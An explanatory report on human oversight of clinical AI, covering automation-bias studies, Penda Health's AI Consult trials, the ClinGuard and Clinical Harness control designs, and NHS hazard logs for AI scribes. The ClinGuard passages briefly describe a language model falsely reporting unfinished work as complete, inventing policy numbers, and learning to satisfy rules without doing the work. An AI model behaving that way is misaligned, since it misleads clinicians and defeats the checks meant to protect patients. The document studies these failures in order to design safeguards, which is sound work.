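CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. Physicians using it had a final error rate of 17.4%, of which 8.3 percentage points came from CORA's errors that they failed to catch and 9.1 from correct answers that they didn't accept. They did much better with CORA than without it, but they would have made fewer errors if they had accepted all of its answers.

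That is a weak argument for removing the physician, because the questions were exam-style and the sample included only those for which CORA had classified the evidence it found as sufficient. But the calculation shows that pressing reviewers to be more sceptical can backfire. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will raise both c and w, and when the model is usually right, a small rise in w can cancel a large rise in c.

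Other studies have found the same reluctance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial of 50 American physicians, published in 2024. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access may have dismissed good advice, or they may have got worse answers from the model than the researchers did.

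The balance between trusting wrong outputs and distrusting correct ones also depends on the system. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank outputs by how much they would rely on them. With a reasoning model, they trusted a wrong output 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times. With an agentic system, the counts were 49 and 5. Most of the improvement came from physicians distrusting fewer correct outputs, which a study measuring only automation bias would have missed.

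### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments used written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis does too. This could exaggerate how often clinicians miss wrong outputs. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis may become obvious by the next morning. Participants in a 20-minute online survey also have less reason to be careful than someone responsible for a patient.

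The experiments may also understate how often clinicians miss wrong outputs. The planted errors affected between 30% and 50% of the cases in the mammogram and ChatGPT experiments, and anyone who notices one error will probably look harder for the next. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 200 cases may go for days without seeing a mistake. Participants also know they are being studied, and they don't have patients waiting.

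Which effect is larger probably depends on the work. The experiments may well underestimate how often clinicians catch wrong outputs for inpatients, whom staff see many times, but may overestimate it for high-volume checks that nobody revisits, such as a quick look at X-rays that software has ruled out.

### Reviews that take 1.2 seconds

The participants in these experiments all looked at the case, but reviewers in practice may not. In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected claims in about 1.2 seconds each on average. Cigna replied that the tool behind the rejections was simple sorting technology, not AI. The distinction may matter for laws that apply only to AI, but a doctor who spends about a second on a claim is no more likely to notice a sorting rule's mistake than a model's.

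At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor would get through 3,000 claims an hour. Doctors could have spent a minute or longer on at most 2% of the claims, since any more would have pushed the average above 1.2 seconds. They could therefore have caught at most 2% of the errors that take a minute's reading to find.

This reasoning holds only if the timestamps cover all the time the doctors spent. A doctor might have read the file before the clock started. Timestamps also can't show that a rejection was wrong, because some claims are so clearly outside a policy that a second is enough to judge them.

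Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A timestamp can show that a review was too short to do this, but a long review is much weaker evidence that the doctor was careful, because a file left open during a phone call looks the same in the log as one the doctor read carefully.

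## Language-model assistants: warnings in Kenyan clinics and designs that require sign-off

AI Consult, a language-model assistant at Penda Health in Nairobi, looks for mistakes in the records clinicians write, whereas in the experiments on automation bias, clinicians checked the work of an AI. The assistant can warn clinicians but can't stop them from doing anything, and they decide what to do about the mistakes it finds.

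Software that sends referrals or changes orders itself may need stronger controls. Researchers have proposed designs that hold such an action until it satisfies a set of rules and, for riskier actions, until a person signs off. No clinic has used any of the three designs described below on a patient.

### What green, yellow and red mean

Penda runs 16 clinics that offer primary and urgent care day and night. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant and its first large evaluation.

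An early version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The January 2025 version runs in the background of every visit. Each time the clinician moves on from one of five parts of the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs), the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with Penda's instructions and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

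| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A red alert is not a hard stop. After acknowledging it, the clinician can change the decision or leave it as it is.

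Penda set the boundaries between the colours by giving the model written examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning, while most gaps in the patient's history do not. The model's early warnings about those gaps were reasonable, but acting on them all would have required too much change in how clinicians worked. The tiers therefore reflect what busy clinicians will tolerate as well as the possible harm.

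Timing mattered too. Penda's first idea was to run the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The drug-interaction alerts that appeared when Boston doctors signed an order had a similar problem.

If the model answers late or not at all, the visit goes on as it would have without the tool. This happened often in the first weeks, until Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. The green tick shows the clinician that the model has checked the record and found nothing, rather than failed to run.

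### Fewer errors in the records

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups they describe add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without).

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results below cover the main period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

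| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The raters found a treatment error in about half the visits even when clinicians had the tool. Some of these errors may reflect strict rating, since two physicians who read the same record agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. That disagreement should obscure a difference between the groups rather than create one.

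A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only the record. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes averaged roughly 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. Better notes probably do not explain all of it, because the raters also found fewer inappropriate drugs.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the quality of care, since those who got drugs that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

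Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. Reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but each group had one death that the advice might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain in the group without the tool, where the model ran silently and had flagged the case. The other was an infant with low oxygen in the AI group, for whom the model had produced several red alerts. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because at that point red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not tracking acknowledgements. A log therefore has to record both what the model produced and what appeared on the screen.

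OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and helped with the analysis and writing. Its staff are among the authors. The tool runs on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI says Penda built it.

### Visits "left in red"

Clinicians have to acknowledge every red alert, so Penda would learn little from counting acknowledgements. It tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last answer in at least one category was still red. If the clinician fixes the problem, the model rechecks the record and usually returns yellow or green, so the measure depends on the state of the record at the end of the visit. Penda could calculate it for both groups because the model also ran, without showing its results, for clinicians who didn't have the tool.

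In the first weeks, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red with or without the tool, so the compulsory pop-up had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and started coaching clinicians. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and a respected colleague in each clinic helped the others. Each clinician also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'.

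The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable by then, so we can't tell from the study how much of the fall was due to coaching. The clinicians with the highest rates improved least, and their rates rose again towards the end.

Clinicians also learned to avoid red alerts. The share of visits in which the first answer in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. This learning can make a raw override rate misleading. If 45 of 100 visits start red and clinicians leave 20 of those unchanged, the override rate is 44%. If clinicians learn to avoid the easy mistakes over the next few months, so that only 20 visits start red and they leave 15 of those unchanged, the override rate rises to 75%, even though fewer patients go home with an unresolved problem.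 The left-in-red rate falls from 20% to 15%, which reflects the improvement.

Korom and colleagues also checked the colours against the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a category, grouped by the final colour the model gave that category.

| Category | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
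| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colour gives some indication of the quality of the history, diagnosis and treatment, but not of the choice of tests. A third of the treatments left in green still contained an error.

The measure has other weaknesses. It counts a justified refusal as a failure. One clinician complained that the tool showed red for an injection even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. A high rate can also mean clinicians missed the alerts, didn't read them or disagreed with them, and someone has to look at individual cases to find out which. The model also receives only what the clinician types, so a clinician who worries about their ranking could turn a red alert green by documenting an examination that never took place. Penda used the rate for coaching and praise, which gives clinicians less reason to do this.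 A clinic that tied pay to the rate would have to check records against patients.

### The randomised trial

In a later trial of whether the tool improves patients' health, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though several of the trial's authors work at Penda.

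The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

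The trial confirmed that the tool improves records. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

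Most patients in primary care get better anyway, which makes a benefit hard to detect. The University of Birmingham says a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths. A 14-day outcome can also miss important successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer referred an infant with a heart murmur to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. Without the referral, the child might still have seemed well two weeks later.

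An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases.

The panel disagreed with 716 of the decisions. At least 289 of these must have been cases of partial adherence, even if the panel disagreed with every full acceptance and every outright rejection. A clinician who follows only part of the advice may leave out something important, and a log with only "accepted" and "overridden" cannot record this. If Penda counted only outright rejections, it would report an override rate of 23%, which would look excellent beside the 98% for medication alerts in 2023.

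### One discharge in ClinGuard

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a layer of fixed rules between a language model and a hospital's systems. The model can draft a referral or an order, but it has no permission to carry anything out. Their main example is a patient who is leaving hospital for a nursing facility:

1. At 14:02:11 the order "Discharge to SNF" (skilled nursing facility) opens the transaction.
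2. By 14:02:45 ClinGuard has saved a snapshot of the data it will use, including the active prescriptions, the latest kidney test and the discharge documents. All later checks refer to this snapshot, so nobody can judge the decision by information that arrived afterwards.
3. The model proposes sending a referral packet. One possible facility is close to the family, but nobody has confirmed that it can provide the care. Another can give intravenous antibiotics but is outside the insurer's network.
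4. The transaction is in the tier "Level 1, confirm required", so a case manager has to sign. The signature is still pending.
5. ClinGuard checks the proposal against the hospital's rules. The medication check passes, but the packet lacks a screening form that some patients need before they can enter a nursing facility.
6. The verdict is "revise". ClinGuard drafts a task for staff to obtain the form, after which the check will run again.
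7. At 14:03:10, 59 seconds after the order, ClinGuard writes the record to its ledger.

The rules form five gates, which run in order and stop at the first failure. The first checks permissions and privacy, the second checks that every claim has a source, the third checks compliance with hospital and insurer rules, the fourth checks completeness, and the fifth checks the tier, the responsible person and the signatures. The other possible verdicts are "approve", "veto" and "escalate". If the facility doesn't acknowledge a packet within four hours of its being sent, ClinGuard alerts the case manager.

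The tiers correspond to levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the software only drafts, at Level 1 a person must approve each action, and at Level 2 the software may carry out defined, low-risk administrative steps alone. The hospital grants a level for each unit and type of task, and ClinGuard lowers it automatically if problems such as near misses or long delays accumulate.

ClinGuard and AI Consult have opposite defaults. If ClinGuard can't verify the version of its rules or write to its ledger, it authorises nothing. This prevents unchecked actions, but it can also keep a patient in hospital because a server is down, similar to how the warfarin block in Philadelphia kept patients from drugs they needed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital would need a contingency plan.

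### What the record contains

The decision record is much more detailed than the override logs described so far.

| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Episode and transaction numbers, type of task, version of the care pathway |
| Trigger and context | Triggering event, time of the snapshot, pointers to the patient data, hash of the snapshot |
| Evidence | Source, version, strength, applicability, contraindications, main findings |
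| Rules | Each rule applied, its version, pass or fail, reason codes |
| Alternatives | Options considered, conflicts, reasons for rejecting an option |
| Authority | Tier, level of autonomy, required sign-offs |
| Verdict | Approve, revise, veto or escalate, with instructions for any revision |
| Action | What the software will do, where it will write, whether it succeeded, any reversal |
| Monitoring | Outcome measures, time targets, patient groups for fairness checks |
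| Integrity | Hash of the record, hash of the previous ledger entry, time |

In the worked example, a sign-off has fields only for the signer's role, the status and the time. It has none for the signer's reason or the documents they opened. The record therefore contains much more explanation of the software's verdict than of the human's decision, even though the human's decision is harder to reconstruct later.

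A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Each ledger entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the hash h of entry n is

h(n) = H(contents of entry n, h(n − 1))

where H is the hash function. Suppose entry 500 contains the verdict "revise", and after an accident somebody changes it to "approve". The hash of entry 500 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide this, the forger has to alter entry 501, which breaks the link to entry 502, and so on to the end of the ledger. ClinGuard also signs each entry digitally, so the forger would need the signing key as well. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 0.66 seconds in Wu and colleagues' tests.

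The chain exposes a change only if the check can be trusted. An administrator who controlled the ledger, the key and the checking software could rebuild the whole chain. Deleting the last 50 entries would be even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest hash regularly to an outside witness, to use storage that can't be overwritten, and to keep a read-only copy for its oversight staff. Entries written since the last hash was sent have less protection. A hash also can't show whether an entry was correct when it was made, such as whether a nurse typed the right blood pressure.

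### Tests without an approval

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on records of past hospital patients and on synthetic records. Its checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions that typically took around 25 seconds, and nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the language model.

Wu and colleagues also inserted five kinds of fault into the model's proposals, such as an invented policy number or a report that an unfinished job was complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in the real ones. It caught at least 99% of the faults of each of four kinds. The fifth kind, a missing prerequisite, was harder to score because all the original proposals already lacked a required form. They derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the results show that the checks work as designed but don't show whether they would catch the mistakes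 hospitals make.

In the speed tests, ClinGuard escalated or vetoed all 674 transactions, partly because the data lacked screening forms and insurance records. The check for signatures never ran because none of the proposals listed a required sign-off, so the tests did not cover the step in which a person reads a proposal and signs it. ClinGuard also has no working connection for writing to a commercial record system. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals, and three of them have applied for a patent on the method.

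### Licensed skills and changing tiers

ClinGuard checks individual actions. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, the Clinical Harness, that also controls which software may run at all. Each "skill" is a model or set of rules with a card that states its intended patients, inputs, evidence, known failures and required human review. A skill can run only if its card is registered, and only within its limits. For example, the Harness could block a skill that reads CT scans if the scanner settings were outside the range for which the skill was validated.

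The Harness has four layers, which check inputs and safety limits, store the cards, move the patient along a fixed pathway and keep an append-only log. A clinician must confirm high-risk decisions. If two skills disagree, the software sends the case to review instead of averaging their answers.

Repeated overrides can lead to restriction or suspension of a skill. In ClinGuard, a high override rate instead leads the hospital to consider loosening the check. Both responses can be right, because the first kind of override rejects advice and the second bypasses a block.

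Tiers can also depend on the patient's condition at the time. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, propose four:

| Tier | Example | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Flagging a missing follow-up appointment | Automatic, with a log and the option to override |
| Medium | Suggesting an overdue kidney test after a drug change | A clinician confirms |
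| High | Diagnosis, starting a drug or changing its dose | Human in the loop |
| Critical | Shock, severe excess of potassium in the blood | A human is in command, with an emergency route |

The difference between the middle two tiers is unclear, since a clinician has to approve the output in both. The idea that a task can move to a higher tier is more useful. Booking a follow-up visit is normally low-risk. But if the patient's blood pressure has recently dropped and their kidney test results are getting worse, waiting two weeks for an appointment could be dangerous, so a clinician should decide how soon to see them.

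The system should also not recommend a higher dose of certain heart drugs without recent potassium and kidney results, because those drugs can raise potassium to a dangerous level. This rule protects patients who look stable only because nobody has measured their deterioration, but it could block many recommendations in a hospital with slow laboratories. Zhu and colleagues suggest replaying past cases to the system in their original order to see whether its advice changes when new results arrive.

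| | Before a high-risk step | If something fails or is missing | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | The clinician acknowledges a pop-up | The visit continues | Almost 40,000 visits, then a randomised trial |
| ClinGuard | The rules pass and an authorised person signs | The action waits | Past and synthetic records |
| Clinical Harness | A clinician confirms | The pathway stops or follows a fallback | Nothing yet |
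| Heart-failure scheme | A clinician approves | The system blocks or weakens the recommendation | Nothing yet |

### Wrong models and empty signatures

Xu, Bao and colleagues concede that the Harness can't make an unvalidated model safe. In their example pathway, a skill estimates the risk of osteoporosis from a routine CT scan. Patients with a high estimate go on to further skills and then to a clinician, who confirms, changes or rejects the plan. Patients with a low estimate may receive only educational material. If the skill wrongly gives a low estimate, the patient never reaches the step that requires a signature, even if the data are complete, the version is registered and the log is perfect. The only protection is to test the skill before registering it, as Xu, Bao and colleagues recommend, and to follow up some of the patients it rates as low-risk.

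The compulsory pop-ups in Penda's first month suggest that a system can force people to sign without getting them to read. ClinGuard and the Harness require a signature instead of an acknowledgement, which may carry more weight because the signer becomes responsible. Neither has been tested with real signers. A clinician who confirms everything would also never trigger the Harness's response to repeated overrides.

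ClinGuard raises an alarm when the rules approve every proposal from the language model, since this may mean that the model has learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work. A hospital could apply the same alarm to its human reviewers. Suppose 2% of the proposals that reach a reviewer are wrong, and an attentive reviewer rejects half of those and nothing else. That reviewer rejects one proposal in 100, so the chance of approving 500 in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A run that long would be a good reason to test the reviewer with planted errors.

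## The hazard log of an AI scribe in the English health service

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Other clinicians rely on it when they prescribe, so a missing allergy or an invented dose in the note can harm a patient long after the consultation. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says national plans direct health service organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". It cites a study in which appointments became 8.2% shorter. Organisations that adopt a scribe are also expected to record each hazard and its residual risk.

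### Two standards, one in each pair of hands

NHS England's standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software, and its standard DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital or a general practice. DCB0129 grew out of an earlier version of ISO 14971, according to the consultancy 8fold Governance's *DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2*, so it shares most of its vocabulary with ISO 14971.

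Both organisations appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management who oversees the work. Each organisation records every hazard in a hazard log and writes a safety case report, which presents the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough for a stated use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring and has version control or timestamps.

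The deploying organisation can start from the manufacturer's documents but can't adopt them unchanged. The manufacturer doesn't know how noisy the rooms are, how rushed the staff will be or what other checks the patient will pass through.

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than having to comply. Parliament has since changed the underlying law to "must comply" and extended it to IT providers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only in future revisions. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England has yet to publish its response or revise the text, so the 2018 versions remain in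 force.

Eleven focus groups met in 2025 to prepare the review. All identified gaps in the standards, including in AI governance, and they consistently found current enforcement of compliance insufficient. They also widely supported a tiered approach similar to the device classes.

### What the guidance on scribes requires

The lawyer Sinclair McAusland noted in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that NHS England first published guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025. The second version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, followed in January 2026. It tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. They should also monitor the scribe with data they collect and analyse independently of the manufacturer. A pilot may last up to four months and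 doesn't exempt the supplier from any of the rules.

The guidance lists hazards for the log, including missing information, delayed outputs and errors of context, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. It also names automation bias as a risk.

According to the guidance, a scribe that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is. The second version of the guidance refers buyers to a national registry, which requires suppliers to have at least a Class 1 device registration. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

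It is unclear how well this works. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. That seems to contradict the registry's requirement. Some of the 27 may not be on the registry, or Stanciuc may not count self-declared registration as regulation. Either way, a buyer can't assume that an outside body has tested the product.

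### How often scribes make mistakes

The most detailed figures come from a 2025 study in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*, as summarised in Praxis EMR's *Ambient AI in Medicine*. (Praxis sells record software and is critical of scribes.) Researchers ran 14 simulated consultations through five commercial scribes. The notes had a mean error rate of 26.3%. Each case had an average of three errors that could cause moderate to severe harm, with a range from 0 to 21.

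Fourteen consultations are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a few bad cases could account for much of the average. The figures also describe drafts that no clinician had yet corrected.

Reports from 2026 mostly describe individual errors. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes cases that the patient group Healthwatch England published in August. One scan found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had the condition. Other tools confused similar drug names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. In California, clinicians at Kaiser Permanente said their scribe often produced inaccurate notes, according to OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026). Such reports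 can be used to identify hazards for a log, but not to estimate how likely each one is, because nobody knows how many correct notes there were for each bad one.

*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. The report is due in summer 2027 and may provide more evidence. HSSIB has already found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

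### An omitted allergy in general practice

NHS England has promised example hazard logs for scribes, but in May 2026 it still listed them as future publications. The example below and all its figures are therefore invented.

English hazard logs usually rate each hazard on a five-by-five grid like this one. The likelihood scale usually uses words, so the numbers of patients here are an addition.

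| Likelihood (patients harmed a year) | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10 or more) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (1 to under 10) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (0.1 to under 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (0.01 to under 0.1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 0.01) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk rated 1 is acceptable. A risk rated 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit, and a 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. The organisation must reduce a risk rated 4 before it uses the product, and a 5 is unacceptable.

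A group of general practices uses an AI scribe in 100,000 consultations a year. In 1,000 of them the patient mentions a drug allergy that isn't yet in the record, and the scribe omits it from 80 of the draft notes. If one in 50 of these omissions leads to a severe reaction, the group should expect 1.6 harmed patients a year. A severe allergic reaction can kill, so the hazard's severity is major.

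| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft note omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | The patient mentions it in passing; the software mishears the drug's name; the model leaves it out as irrelevant to the main complaint |
| Effect | A clinician later prescribes the drug, and the patient has a severe reaction |
| Initial rating | Major severity, high likelihood: 4 |
| Controls | The general practitioner (GP) reads the draft before filing it, and enters allergies in a separate field that the scribe cannot fill |
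| Evidence | In 200 role-played consultations with an omitted allergy, GPs noticed 100 omissions in the draft and entered 75 of the other 100 allergies in the field |
| Residual rating | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Owner | The GP who leads on prescribing |
| Acceptance | The partners accept the risk on the safety officer's advice, for this version of the scribe and for six months |

Reading the draft leaves 40 of the 80 omissions, and adding the separate field leaves ten. The group should then expect one harmed patient every five years. Before it accepts a rating of 3, it has to explain why it can't practically reduce the risk further. It might argue that doing so would require a second person to listen to every recording.

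The initial rating can depend on what the group counts as an existing control. NHS England's template for a hazard log has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) reports that people interpret these terms in many different ways. If the group counts the GP's reading as an existing control, since GPs have always been responsible for their notes, the initial likelihood drops to 0.8 patients a year and the initial rating to 3, so the separate field appears to achieve nothing. The residual risk is the same under both interpretations. When ratings fall further in one log than in another, the difference may only reflect how each group interpreted the terms.

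### The same allergy in an emergency department

A hospital now wants to use the scribe for 50,000 emergency department visits a year. The hazard, the effect and the severity stay the same, but most of the other entries change.

| | General practice | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | The patient mentions the allergy in passing | A paramedic or relative mentions it while several people are talking |
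| Allergies mentioned that are not in the record | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Omitted from the draft | 80 | 150 |
| Left after the clinician reads the draft | 40 | 100 |
| Left after the separate allergy field | 10 | 25 |
| Omissions that lead to a severe reaction | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Patients harmed a year | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Residual rating | 3 | 4 |
| Owner | Lead GP for prescribing | Consultant in charge of the department |

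Doctors in the emergency department catch only a third of the omissions, because they often finish their notes after seeing several other patients. An omission is also more dangerous there, because a nurse may give an antibiotic intravenously within the hour. A GP's patient may not need one for months, and a pharmacist may ask about allergies then.

With the same scribe and two controls, the hospital gets a risk rating of 4 and can't go ahead. It could make its prescribing system ask the doctor to confirm allergies with the patient or a relative before the first dose. If that catches 20 of the remaining 25 omissions, the expected harm falls to 0.25 patients a year and the rating to 3. But an unconscious patient can't answer, and a prompt that nobody can bypass could delay urgent treatment, as the warfarin block did in Philadelphia. The hospital would have to record that delay in the log as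 a new hazard.

### Likelihoods that nobody has measured

The hospital's decision depends heavily on the estimate that one omission in 20 leads to a severe reaction. If the safety officer had written one in 50, as the practices did, the first two controls would have reduced the expected harm to 0.5 patients a year. The rating would have been 3, and the hospital might not have added the prompt. Neither figure comes from data, and if a log records only "medium" or "high", readers can't see the guess behind the rating.

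The omission rate is easier to measure, though a random audit would be slow. Only 3% of the visits involve an unrecorded allergy, so a sample of 1,000 notes would contain about 30 such visits and perhaps three omissions. The hospital would do better to search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and compare those visits with the finished notes. This search would miss cases where the software misheard the word, so the auditors would also need to listen to some recordings.

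A hospital can check its hazard log against what patients said only while the supplier keeps the audio. An omission leaves no trace in the note, so once the supplier deletes the recording, nobody can show what the patient said. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps each type of data.

Recordings would also help answer a question raised by Patient Safety Learning about whether scribes should be held to a higher standard than clinicians. Doctors who type their own notes also forget to record allergies. If they left out 12% of allergies, a scribe that left out 10% would be a small improvement even before anyone read the draft. The hazard log has no column for this comparison, so a hospital could reject a scribe that was safer than its existing practice.

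### "The clinician checks the note"

Clinician review is the obvious control for almost every error a scribe can make, and the guidance requires it. A doctor reading the note may notice that an invented dose looks wrong, but to catch an omitted allergy, the doctor has to remember what the patient said and realise that it is missing. A hospital that measures how often doctors catch invented doses shouldn't use that figure for omissions.

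*AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, by rationals, recounts a case in which a staff check failed. Annie, a tool that writes summaries, produced one for a London man who had been to hospital with tonsillitis. It listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina, and drugs with doses. A member of staff noticed problems and corrected the draft, but was distracted and saved the original version. The man was later invited to a diabetic eye screening. A health service representative called it "a one-off case of human error". In a hazard log, however, saving the wrong version would be a foreseeable cause, and the software could prevent it by discarding the original once somebody had edited it.

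Tim Cooper, a GP who works for the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Training is worth having, but the trained physicians in Pakistan still missed many errors in ChatGPT's advice. The separate allergy field is a better control because it doesn't depend on a clinician noticing that something is missing from a fluent paragraph.

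Doctors may not spend the time a scribe saves on checking its drafts. NHS England reports that emergency departments in its study saw 13.4% more patients per shift. If doctors use the saved time to see more patients, they will have more drafts to read in the same shift. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the scribe's errors should remeasure the share they catch once the scribe is in routine use.

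### After an update

A residual rating applies to one version of the product in one setting. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160* says that the organisation keeps updating the documents until it retires the system, and stresses that suppliers constantly release changes that somebody has to assess for safety. A minister's 2024 letter, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, likewise said that risk management must continue through "version upgrades".

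An update can undo a control without making the model less accurate. Suppose the supplier adds a feature that fills in the allergy field from the conversation. Clinicians welcome it because it saves typing. But when the scribe misses an allergy, the allergy is now missing from both the note and the field, so checking the field no longer helps clinicians find omissions they missed when reading the note.

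In the general practices, the expected number of patients harmed rises from 0.2 to 0.8 a year, but the rating stays at 3, so a safety officer who looked only at the ratings would see no change. In the emergency department, the expected number rises from 0.25 to 1 a year and the rating returns to 4, but the hospital will find this out only if somebody reopens the log.

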